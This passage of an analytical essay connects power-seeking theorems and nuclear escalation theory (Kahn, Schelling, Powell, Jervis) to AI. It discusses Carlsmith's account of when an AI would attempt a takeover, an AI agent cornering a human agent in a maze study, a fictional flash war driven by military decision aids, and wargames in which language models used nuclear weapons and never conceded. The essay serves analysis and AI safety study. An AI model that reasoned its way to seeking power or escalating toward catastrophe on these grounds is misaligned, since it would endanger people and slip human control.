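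Acquiring the means can also remove the reason to wait in the middle of the ladder. Suppose the planner's forces are ready enough to take it from peace to any rung in a single step. It then has five options at rung 0 even with one step left, which is as many as it could have at any rung. So a planner that values options, looks far enough ahead and has no rival would seek the means to fight at every rung, and could get them without leaving rung 0.

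## An opponent who can take options away

In the one-player ladder, no one could react to the planner. A rival can defeat the planner's attempt to climb, and can also take options away if the planner stays where it is.

### When a gamble keeps more options open

Suppose a planner in a crisis can reach four end states if it waits. As before, each has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, so waiting gives it a POWER of 4/5. If the planner escalates, it wins with probability q and can then choose among nine settlements, which is worth 9/10. If it loses, the rival leaves it only one end state, worth 1/2.

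Turner and colleagues compare risky actions by the average POWER of the states they lead to. By that test, with k end states after waiting and m after winning, escalating seeks more POWER if

q × m/(m + 1) + (1 − q) × 1/2 > k/(k + 1)

With k = 4 and m = 9, q has to exceed 0.75. If losing destroys the planner, so that failure is worth 0, q has to exceed about 0.89.

A bigger prize lowers the required q only a little. Even if winning opened so many settlements that its POWER came close to 1, the planner would still need a q above 0.6. A threat to the options the planner already has lowers the required q more. If waiting carries a 50 percent chance that the rival will reduce the planner to one end state, waiting is worth 0.65, and the planner needs a q of 0.375.

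| If the planner waits | If it escalates and loses | q needed |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps four end states | It keeps one | 0.75 |
| It keeps four end states | It is destroyed | 0.89 |
| It has a 50% chance of being cut to one | It keeps one | 0.375 |
| It has a 50% chance of being cut to one | It is destroyed | 0.72 |

In this model, escalation dominance corresponds to a high q, which means the planner can expect to win by escalating. A vulnerable planner will escalate at a lower q. For example, a planner with an even chance of winning would wait if its four end states were safe, but would escalate if it had a 50 percent chance of losing three of them, even though it is no stronger in the second case.

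These thresholds apply to a planner that doesn't yet know its goal. If the planner knows its goal, and the nine settlements are all different from the four end states, escalating at q = 0.75 is the better choice for about 45 percent of goals. Even when victory is certain, waiting is better for 31 percent of goals, because for those goals the best of the thirteen outcomes is one of the original four.

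### Whether the rival knows it is losing

The rival can also concede. Suppose that if it does, the planner gets six end states and the rival keeps three. If both sides wait, each keeps four. If they fight, the winner has nine and the loser has one. The planner's true chance of winning is 0.8.

For the planner, fighting is worth 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 it gets by waiting, but a concession from the rival is worth about 0.86. For the rival, conceding is worth 0.75 and fighting only 0.58. So a rival that knows the odds, and expects the planner to act on them, will concede at a low rung. The planner then gets more without climbing than it could expect from climbing.

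The outcome changes if the rival misjudges the odds. The table assumes that the rival thinks the planner shares its estimate.

| Planner's true chance of winning | Rival's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | The rival concedes, and nobody climbs |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | The rival expects the planner to wait, so it stands firm, and the planner climbs |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | The rival concedes to a planner that would not have climbed |

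Climbing is therefore most likely where dominance is real but the rival doubts it. The rival may stand firm even if it isn't confident of winning. With an estimate of 0.5, it would rather concede than fight, since fighting is worth only 0.70 to it. But it stands firm because it thinks a planner with even odds would not risk a war.

Recognition prevents a climb only if the rival offers enough. With a 95 percent chance of winning, the planner's gamble is worth 0.88, more than the value of six or seven settlements, so the rival would have to concede eight. This probably overstates the danger, because the model leaves out any damage the planner would suffer from the fighting itself. Including such damage would make a smaller concession acceptable.

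### A pre-emptive strike for dominance

The planner could try to correct the rival's estimate by displaying its forces. But the rival would also learn from the display how much it could lose by waiting, and the rival can strike too.

With the same values, if whichever side strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning, then striking first is worth 0.74, being struck first 0.66, and waiting in safety 0.80. If each side trusts the other to wait, neither attacks. But a side will strike if it thinks the other is more than about 43 percent likely to attack. Each side also knows that the other is making this calculation, which gives it another reason to raise its estimate of the chance of attack.

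*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article by three American officers, describes how decision aids could bring about such a war. It opens with a fictional "flash war" on 17 May 2024, when China and the United States have each fielded an AI system that analyses intelligence and recommends strategy. Neither system can authorise lethal action, but the Chinese one, AMAS, can automatically raise the readiness of logistics, cyber and space systems.

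A Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with a classified weapons package on board. An American carrier group enters the region ten minutes later. AMAS begins raising readiness. The American system, EARS, detects this and warns that China may be planning to seize islands. It recommends a stronger posture as a deterrent, and American leaders order a show of force. AMAS interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends "achieving escalation dominance" through a limited pre-emptive strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders believe the attack could start at any moment and approve the strike 45 minutes after the collision. EARS then recommends a limited nuclear strike. It correctly predicts that China will respond in kind but spare the American homeland, and millions of people die.

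In the model, the fear of attack drives the decision, since nothing in the story suggests that China's chances of winning improved that morning. The strike doesn't achieve dominance by RAND's definition, because the United States can still escalate effectively. AMAS evaluated the rung it was about to enter but missed or misjudged the reply at the next one.

The story also complicates the one-player result that a planner can safely gain options by preparing its forces. AMAS's automatic preparations keep China's options open, but EARS treats them as a threat. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely such a sequence is. Price and colleagues use it to argue that keeping a human in charge of each weapon gives limited protection if the humans rely on machines to judge the enemy's intentions.

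### POWER with several players

So far, POWER has measured what one planner can achieve in a world with fixed odds. With several players, what each can achieve depends on what the others do. Jacob Stavrianos, working under Turner's mentorship, proposed a definition for this case. It fixes a strategy for every player, meaning a rule for how the player acts given its goal. A player's POWER is then the best reward it could get by changing only its own action, averaged over the goals it might have:

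POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is player i's goal, aᵢ is its action, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and fᵢ is its expected reward. The maximum is over the player's actions, and the average E is over its goals. A player has the most POWER when all the others help it and the least when they all work against it.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its strategy alone. This is because a player's POWER is never less than the reward it is getting, and equals that reward only if the player is already making its best reply.

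For example, suppose an attacker picks the north or south road and a defender guards one of them. The attacker gets 1 if its road is open, and otherwise the defender gets 1. If the attacker always goes south and the defender always guards the north, the attacker has a POWER of 1. The defender also has a POWER of 1, because it could win by guarding the south. If both instead choose either road with equal probability, each has a POWER of 1/2, and the total falls from 2 to 1.

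When players in a constant-sum game make no mistakes, one can gain POWER only if another loses it. Less skilled players can all have a lot of it, because each could exploit the others' errors. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, which would give capable rivals more reason to compete for it.

A nuclear crisis, however, is not a constant-sum game. In the earlier example of Blue and Red, their values add up to −2 if Red wins the province conventionally and −1,100 after an all-out war. Both lose enormously in an all-out war, so they share an interest in avoiding one even though they disagree about the province.

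At the opposite extreme, all players have the same rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each then has as much POWER as in its best case, so one player can gain POWER without another losing any. This can hold only if the players coordinate. Two allies may both follow a mediocre plan that neither can improve by changing only its own actions. By Stavrianos's definition, both then have less POWER than they could. Rivals who both want to avoid war can get stuck in the same way.

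Most conflicts lie between these extremes. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a measure of how far players' interests coincide, but doesn't claim to have found the definitive one. It also considers the best result each player can guarantee without cooperation. This guaranteed result is closer than Stavrianos's POWER to what strategists call freedom of action, because it doesn't depend on the rival keeping to a particular strategy. In the road example, it is 1/2 for each side, even when the rival plays badly.

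Agents that share a goal can be vulnerable in a different way. Li and Dennis (2023) warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained only to do well at a joint task can concentrate power in one of them. If that agent fails or turns hostile, it can ruin the result for everyone.

### An AI that can corner a human

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied agents with independent goals, meaning that one agent's rewards reveal nothing about the other's. They placed two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open cells. They trained the human agent, then froze its behaviour and trained the AI agent against it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated how much reward each agent could expect from every combination of positions.

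They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A correlation of −1 would mean that the better a position was for one agent, the worse it was for the other, while 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every case, though the agents' goals were unrelated. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both lost POWER by standing next to each other and so did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, and the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, though they call the observation anecdotal.

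The set-up favours conflict in two ways. First, rewards depend on the positions of both agents together, so each agent has, in effect, a random preference about where the other stands. Real parties with unrelated goals may not care what the other does. Second, the human agent can't change its behaviour after the AI arrives, so it can't recognise the AI's dominance or make a concession. Also, because POWER averages over goals, the result doesn't show that an AI with a particular goal would block the corridor.

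On a smaller grid, Harris and Suo also varied how similar the two agents' goals were. Agents with identical goals had identical POWER. The correlation in POWER became positive only when the correlation between the agents' rewards rose above about 0.2, though that figure depends on how Harris and Suo mixed identical and independent goals. In this model, one agent's freedom of action comes at the other's expense unless their goals are somewhat similar.

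A rival can reduce the planner's empowerment without blocking any of its actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models an agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and other agents' actions as noise, which limits how much control the agent has over what happens to it. An unpredictable rival would therefore lower the planner's empowerment at every rung where the two interact. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) derives conditions under which an assistant that helps one party lowers a bystander's empowerment. Similarly, a state that arms an ally for defence could lower the empowerment of the ally's neighbour, even without being hostile to it.

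### How easily an AI could take power

Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for AI takeover in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argues that showing power would be useful to an AI isn't enough to predict whether it will seek power. The choice depends on how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would value the world after one, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

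Four of these factors have a counterpart in the threshold for escalation. The exception is the AI's dislike of the steps involved, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. A planner that refuses to kill civilians might stay on a low rung no matter how much POWER it could gain by climbing, and a count of end states can't represent that refusal.

Carlsmith's account also shows why it matters how satisfied the AI already is. When failure is worth nothing, q has to exceed the value of waiting divided by the value of winning. In the first example, this is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has. If it is already 99 percent sure and a failed takeover would destroy the paperclip, it needs a better than 99 percent chance of success. Carlsmith likewise writes that even a 1 percent risk of losing the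 paperclip would make a takeover less appealing.

The condition of what the AI wins also matters. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons in order to take it. If the war in the escalation example destroyed five of the nine settlements, winning would leave the planner with four end states, the same number as waiting, so any chance of losing would make escalation the worse choice.

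According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for the world after a takeover would be enough to motivate it. This fits Tarsney's view that power-seeking results are most predictive when absolute power is within reach.

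In a later essay, Carlsmith calls it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and could help restrain it. He also argues that designers can shape an AI's options as well as its motives. In the escalation model, they could lower q by strengthening defences, or make waiting better for the planner.

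A reader objected in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 post that even an easy takeover may not be worthwhile. An AI could sell its services, accumulate wealth lawfully and trade with others, without the expense of a war or the risk of defeat. Compromise may also become more rewarding as a takeover becomes easier. As with the rival's concession, the planner's strength raises the value of not fighting.

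Another commenter expected the peaceful alternative to be worth close to nothing to such an AI, since its values would hardly overlap with ours. If that is right, even a small chance of success would be enough to make conflict worthwhile for the AI. But an AI could gain from trading with people without sharing their values. One that wanted paperclips, for example, could buy a great many. How much peace is worth to the AI therefore depends partly on whether people would let it keep what it earned.

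### Does the side that escalates usually win?

A more sweeping argument is that escalation is a general law of competition. Under this law, when rivals can choose between milder and more extreme strategies, and escalating gives an advantage, whoever goes to the highest viable level tends to dominate those who hold back. For example, a company that gives up its ethics for speed beats a more careful one, and sensational posts attract more attention than accurate ones. On this view, norms and treaties can delay escalation but seldom remove the pressure for it.

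A simple formal version ranks the strategies from least to most escalatory and assumes that the highest one yields more than the others after subtracting its risk. The conclusion is that, given enough time, the highest strategy is almost certain to dominate, but this follows almost directly from the assumption. The thresholds are meant to show when that assumption holds, and with four end states safe and nine to win, it holds only if q exceeds 0.75.

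The argument also gives each strategy a fixed value, whatever the opponent does. Both higher levels open to Blue would count as viable, even though Red's willingness to fight on made them worse for Blue than staying at the current level. The most extreme viable strategy in a nuclear crisis is all-out war, and no definition of dominance in the strategic literature requires a state to start one.

Time doesn't necessarily favour the side that escalates either. A side that wins each confrontation with a probability of 0.9, but is destroyed by a single defeat, has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten confrontations. The argument is probably right that somebody in a large enough population will eventually try the most extreme strategy, but that doesn't mean they will come to dominate.

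The argument is more plausible in a market with many firms. Most firms that gamble may fail, but the few that succeed can grow large enough to set the terms for everyone else, and anyone who looks only at the leading firms will see mostly successful gamblers. This kind of selection requires many competitors, and the damage from a failed gamble must fall mainly on the firm that took it. A confrontation between two nuclear powers meets neither condition.

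## Bargaining strength gained by giving options up

Suppose a lone planner can reach three end states and then gains access to a fourth. It goes to the fourth if that is the best and ignores it otherwise, so it can do at least as well as before. The same is true when the planner faces a rival whose behaviour never changes. Stavrianos's definition of POWER holds the other players' strategies fixed, so a player's POWER can't fall when the player gains an action.

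Keeping options open can hurt the planner when its rival reacts to what the planner is able to do. A rival that knows the planner could back down may push harder, leaving the planner worse off than if it had no such option. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

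In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the seller knows this, he can hold out for nearly that much. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the house for less, even though the bet only added a penalty to some of his choices. The trick fails if the seller can find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet.

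### A game of Chicken

The same reasoning applies to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the version below, each side can concede or stand firm. The planner's result comes first in each cell.

| | Rival concedes | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planner concedes | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Planner stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to stand firm if the other will concede, and to concede if the other will stand firm. In the only equilibrium in which both sides follow the same strategy, each stands firm half the time. Conceding is then worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and standing firm is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. A quarter of the time, both stand firm and get nothing.

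Suppose the planner removes its option to concede, and the rival sees it do so. The rival now gets 1 if it concedes and 0 if it doesn't, so it concedes and the planner gets 4. Forrest Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, recalls that Schelling used to tell his students to win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window and making sure the other driver saw it. If a planner that can't concede gains the option to, and the rival knows, the planner's expected result falls from 4 to 2.

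If both sides throw away their steering wheels, each gets 0. Suppose each side must decide whether to bind itself without knowing the other's choice, and that if neither does, they play the original game, which gives each an average of 2. Binding itself gives a side 4 if its rival stays free and 0 if its rival is also bound. Staying free gives it 2 against a free rival and 1 against a bound one. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side binds itself two thirds of the time and gets an average of only 1.33. The chance that both stand firm rises from 25 percent in the original game to about 47 percent. Either side would benefit greatly from being the only one able to commit, but when both can, both do worse than if neither could.

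Commitment also works only if the rival learns of it. Otherwise the rival still stands firm half the time and the planner still averages 2. Schelling points out that a side can gain from being unable to receive messages, provided its rival knows this, because no message can then stop that side from committing itself. So a planner in a bargain sometimes has a reason to avoid free information, which a lone planner never has.

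Giving up options can also help end a confrontation. Schelling imagines twenty people held up by a man with a gun and six bullets. They can overwhelm him if they accept losing six people, so they can threaten to rush him. But he has little reason to surrender if he expects them to kill him afterwards. They are in a stronger position if they can also bind themselves to spare his life. A planner that understood commitment might therefore give up its ability to strike a rival to bring both sides down the ladder.

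### Threats that leave something to chance

A nuclear power can't easily give up the option of backing down, because few governments would make all-out war automatic over a province, and rivals would doubt one that claimed it had. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, wrote that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational. Of the four ways he listed to overcome this, only binding oneself irrevocably removes an option outright. The others are putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational.

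Saying that it might go to war doesn't make a government's threat credible. Schelling argued that a government that says this is admitting that it still controls the decision, so its rival will expect it to choose survival. He proposed leaving part of the decision to something outside the government's control, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre. The government can then credibly threaten to create a risk of war, even if it would never choose to start one.

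The purest form of the threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts an all-out war if a certain number comes up. The threatener switches the box on, shows the rival that nobody can switch it off until the rival complies, and waits. The odds of war have to be low, because both sides are in danger until the rival complies. If the risk is 1 percent a week and the rival takes five weeks to comply, both sides face a total risk of about 5 percent. A box that was certain to start a war on the first day couldn't make the rival do anything that took longer than a day.

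Real crises have no such box, but Schelling thought limited war had much the same effect. Fighting creates opportunities for mistakes, and expanding it creates more. A side might enter a limited war it doesn't expect to win because the war raises the risk of a much larger one, and the rival can lower that risk by giving way. A side might climb to a rung where it is weaker for the same reason. Escalation dominance can't explain that move, since the side has no advantage on the higher rung.

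Kahn, too, called escalation a "competition in risk-taking" and compared it to Chicken, according to a 1965 review of *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books. He warned that the chance of war from playing the game once too often might be very high, and that the danger could come to look less real than the gains and prestige at stake.

Morgan cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a successful use of brinkmanship. Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the president might not be able to hold back an attack on Cuba if the crisis didn't end soon. Khrushchev then backed down. But Morgan says the episode frightened both governments so much that they avoided direct confrontations for the rest of the Cold War and fought through proxies. He also thinks brinkmanship gives little guidance for conflicts well below the nuclear threshold,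 or for those that have already crossed it.

### How much risk a side will bear

A side's willingness to run these risks depends on how it values three outcomes. Let r be the chance that standing firm leads to war, and suppose that otherwise the rival concedes. Standing firm is better than conceding if

(1 − r) × win + r × war > concede

Rearranging gives

r < (win − concede)/(win − war)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of war at which standing firm is still worthwhile. In the game of Chicken above, it is (4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 0.75. If conceding were worth 3, because the planner had little at stake, the critical risk would fall to 0.25. If conceding were worth only 0.2, it would rise to 0.95.

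The formula doesn't include the number of tanks or warheads on each side. The thresholds in the earlier example of Blue and Red were critical risks, and Red's rose because it had more at stake, not more weapons. A change in the balance of forces alters a side's critical risk only if it changes how good or bad one of the three outcomes would be, as the defences that Gray and Payne wanted might have done.

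But the critical risk is only how much risk a side is willing to bear. The risk it actually faces may depend heavily on both sides' forces and how they use them.

### Powell's models of brinkmanship

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's ideas into formal games. In the standard version, two sides take turns choosing whether to give in or raise the chance that the crisis runs out of control. Neither side chooses all-out war, but it may break out by chance before either gives in. Each side knows its own critical risk but has only a rough idea of its rival's.

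The contest resembles an auction in which the bids are risks and both bidders have to run them. If each side knew the other's critical risk, the less resolute side would expect to lose and would give in at the start. Without that knowledge, the sides run real risks because each hopes that the other will give in first. The more resolute side can lose if it overestimates its rival's resolve and gives in too soon.

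Military strength plays almost no part in this version, largely by assumption, as Powell (2015) concedes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. Leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off in which using more force improved their military position but made nuclear war more likely. Powell therefore changed the model so that the challenger also chooses how much military power to use.

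A simplified example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the challenger uses an amount of force m, between 0 and 1, and m is also its chance of winning a limited war. Winning is worth 4 and losing 1, as when a side concedes in Chicken. The war becomes nuclear with probability k × m, and a nuclear war is worth 0. The challenger's expected result is

(1 − km) × (1 + 3m)

The best amount of force is (3 − k)/(6k), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, the challenger should use 0.83 of its available force. With k at 1, it should use 0.33, and with k at 2 only 0.08. The more sharply force raises the nuclear risk, the less of it the challenger should use, even if it has plenty.

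This example leaves out the rival's resolve, which Powell includes. He found that the challenger uses less power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender, and that a sharper trade-off makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at lower ones, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. A planner in this model might well acquire the means to win at a higher rung and then leave most of them unused.

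### Does superiority on a rung matter?

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the sceptical view in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979) and later books. He argued that because each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, an advantage at some rung of the escalation ladder didn't protect the stronger side from destruction. The weaker side could still raise the risk of all-out war, which takes little strength. If the stronger side feared that risk more, it would give way despite its advantage. Escalation dominance would then bring little benefit unless the rival mistakenly believed that it mattered.

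His opponents reply that superiority itself makes a side more resolute, a theory Kroenig tested on past crises. A memo on the Stanton Foundation's website derives this greater "effective resolve" from a standard brinkmanship model.

The critical-risk formula shows what the two camps disagree about. If winning is still worth 4 and conceding 1, but war is worth −1,000, which is closer to what Jervis had in mind, the critical risk is 3/1,004, or about 0.3 percent. If superiority halved the damage a side would suffer, so that war was worth −500, its critical risk would be about 0.6 percent. Both figures are tiny, but the outcome depends on which side's is larger, and the superior side can bear about twice the risk. So it isn't enough for Jervis to show that war would be a catastrophe for both sides.

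His conclusion would be better supported if leaders didn't distinguish between such catastrophes, or couldn't estimate risks finely enough to act on the difference. This seems plausible, since it is hard to imagine anyone in October 1962 confidently telling a 0.3 percent chance of nuclear war from a 0.6 percent chance. A side's critical risk would also double if it cared twice as much about the dispute, and leaders probably have a clearer sense of what they would lose by conceding than of how many cities would survive.

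Another reply concerns the risk a side has to run rather than its resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) presents *conventional options theory*, which holds that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed rival more easily if it has a limited conventional option that would succeed in battle without crossing the thresholds the challenger wants to avoid. Such an option lets the challenger apply pressure without raising the risk as much. Two sides with the same stakes could then have very different prospects if only one has a usable move on the middle rungs.

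Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, gives a reason why conventional strength might lower the risk. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents and misjudgements. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

Here n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents, and α measures how quickly wars end by conventional means. If both are 1, a war between equals has a 20 percent chance of becoming nuclear. That chance falls to about 8 percent if one side is 90 percent likely to win. A weak defender that builds up its forces may therefore make a war more likely to become nuclear at first, because the two sides become more equal.

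Schram uses the model to explain why Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly and decisively. He thinks Powell's model fits restraint, such as India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999, but can't explain Hungary. In Schram's account, acting more aggressively can be the cautious choice because it shortens the period in which something might go wrong. He also finds that a defender may need more conventional force than it would without nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk makes fighting less attractive to the defender too, so its promise to fight is harder to believe.

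Schram's result depends on the assumption that the rate of nuclear accidents stays the same however lopsided the war is. He suggests that future research examine cases in which a larger first blow raises the nuclear risk. One such case could be the one Fitzsimmons feared, in which a losing state resorts to limited nuclear use. A quick victory would then reduce the risk of a nuclear accident but increase the risk that the losing state uses nuclear weapons in desperation.

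Jervis's argument is strongest at the top of the ladder, where extra warheads do little to make war bearable. It is weaker on the middle rungs, where usable forces can change how much risk a side must take to get what it wants. Even there, a rival with enough at stake may accept the risk.

### Climbing in order to lose options

A planner can therefore escalate for the opposite reason to the one in the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues describe planners that keep options open, but a planner that understands Schelling might climb because it will find it harder to stop on the higher rung, and because its rival can see this. An outside observer could see the same troop movements and raised alert level in both cases.

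A defender of the theorems can reply that binding oneself is another action. A Markov decision process can include the rival's reaction in its transition probabilities, and a planner that can bind itself then does at least as well as one that can't. The rival's concession may also leave the planner with more end states, as in the earlier model of a crisis, where a concession gave it six and waiting gave it four. The planner could therefore sensibly give up its ability to retreat in exchange for more options later.

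This reply is correct, so commitment doesn't contradict the theorems. But it requires the model's builder to know how the rival will react, and to assume that the rival won't change its behaviour as the planner's changes. It also makes the planner harder to predict, because a planner that values options could either keep the steering wheel to preserve options now or throw it away because that may create options later.

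The motive is seldom clear from a single escalation either. Schelling warned that an observer can rarely tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, intuitively or by accident. RAND's monograph distinguishes "instrumental" escalation, meant to improve a side's position directly, from "suggestive" escalation, meant to send a signal, but the same air strike could serve either purpose. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter would have to change the situation and see whether the planner still escalated.

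| Change to the situation | Planner that wants the options at the higher rung | Planner that wants to bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can't see the climb | Still climbs | Stays where it is |
| The rival will behave the same way whatever the planner does | Still climbs | Stays where it is |
| The planner can have a free way back down, and the rival would know | Accepts it | Refuses it |
| Two routes lead to the same rung, and only one lets the planner turn back | Takes the route that lets it turn back | Takes the other route, if the rival can see |

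The most informative test is probably to offer the planner an option to de-escalate later, asking for nothing in return. A planner that only wanted options would have no reason to refuse, but one trying to bind itself would refuse because, if it accepted, its rival would no longer expect it to stand firm.

The experimenter should also make the same offer in secret. Both planners would then accept, since a planner that benefits from appearing trapped can still use a hidden exit. If a planner accepts the offer in secret but refuses it in the open, it is probably trying to influence what its rival believes. If it refuses both times, it may distrust the offer, or its goal may be to reach the higher rung and stay there.

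## How language models climb the ladder in simulated crises

Unlike the planners considered so far, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) has no goals that somebody wrote down in numbers. Researchers test whether it would escalate by putting it in charge of a fictional state and watching what it does.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models in a wargame among invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Later studies have tested newer models and tried to find out what makes them escalate.

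### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed of these is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

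The models chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. He gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that acted at a higher level than its rival gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game.

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but one of the game's random accidents raised it to the top of the ladder.

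| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% (accidents) | 7% |

The 95 percent figure is a share of games, not of decisions, and a long game gives each side many chances to cross the tactical threshold once. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at or above that threshold that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also crossed it on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 658 choices, or 11 percent.

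The figure also counts threats along with actions, because it covers every option valued at 450 or more. Two of those options, at 850 and 950, threaten a strategic strike without launching one. On three occasions a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest choice a model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The makeup of his menu, with 21 options above the starting position and eight below it, can't explain the result, since a player choosing at random would have conceded about 27 percent of the time.

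The scoring is a better explanation, because a side that conceded would usually lose territory and get nothing for it. The game had no settlement that both sides might prefer to fighting on. In the earlier model of a crisis, the rival conceded because doing so let it keep three end states.

Escalation seldom made the other side back down. Payne examined responses to 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as strikes, and found that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. After actions at or above the tactical threshold, the rate was 18 percent, or 14 percent by a separate count in his appendix. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) blog post about the study, gives 25 percent as the rate for tactical use, which slightly overstates how often opponents de-escalated after nuclear strikes.

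### What the models meant by dominance

Some of the models explicitly reasoned about escalation dominance. In the game between two copies of Claude, the copy playing the declining power wrote that its superior nuclear arsenal "gives me escalation dominance if this continues". Its opponent had been close to defeat on turn 5 and had concluded that it couldn't win with conventional forces alone. On turn 7 the opponent jumped to a strategic nuclear threat and won. By RAND's definition, the copy that claimed dominance never had it, because its opponent still had an effective way to escalate.

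In another game, Claude credited GPT-5.2 with escalation dominance "because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am". Kahn and RAND would call that willingness resolve. Payne uses "escalation dominance" in a similar way to Claude, defining it as the ability to credibly threaten escalation to the next level. He attributes Claude's success in games without a deadline to its willingness to occupy the higher rungs first. He takes this as support for Kahn, but it fits Schelling's competition in risk-taking at least as well, since neither side's weapons explain who won.

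GPT-5.2 came closer to Beaufre's language on turn 19 of a 20-turn game, when it described a set of tactical nuclear strikes as "intended to deny them freedom of action". An accident then turned those strikes into all-out war. The quoted phrase is ordinary military English, and here it refers to the rival's options. GPT-5.2 was trying to remove them because it was behind on territory and had almost no time left. Nothing in the passage suggests that it was escalating to gain options of its own.

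It is unclear how much weight such passages deserve. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so they couldn't simply invent an assessment to fit the choice. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Payne also gives examples of models appealing to escalation dominance but does not count how often they did so.

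### Climbing from a position of strength

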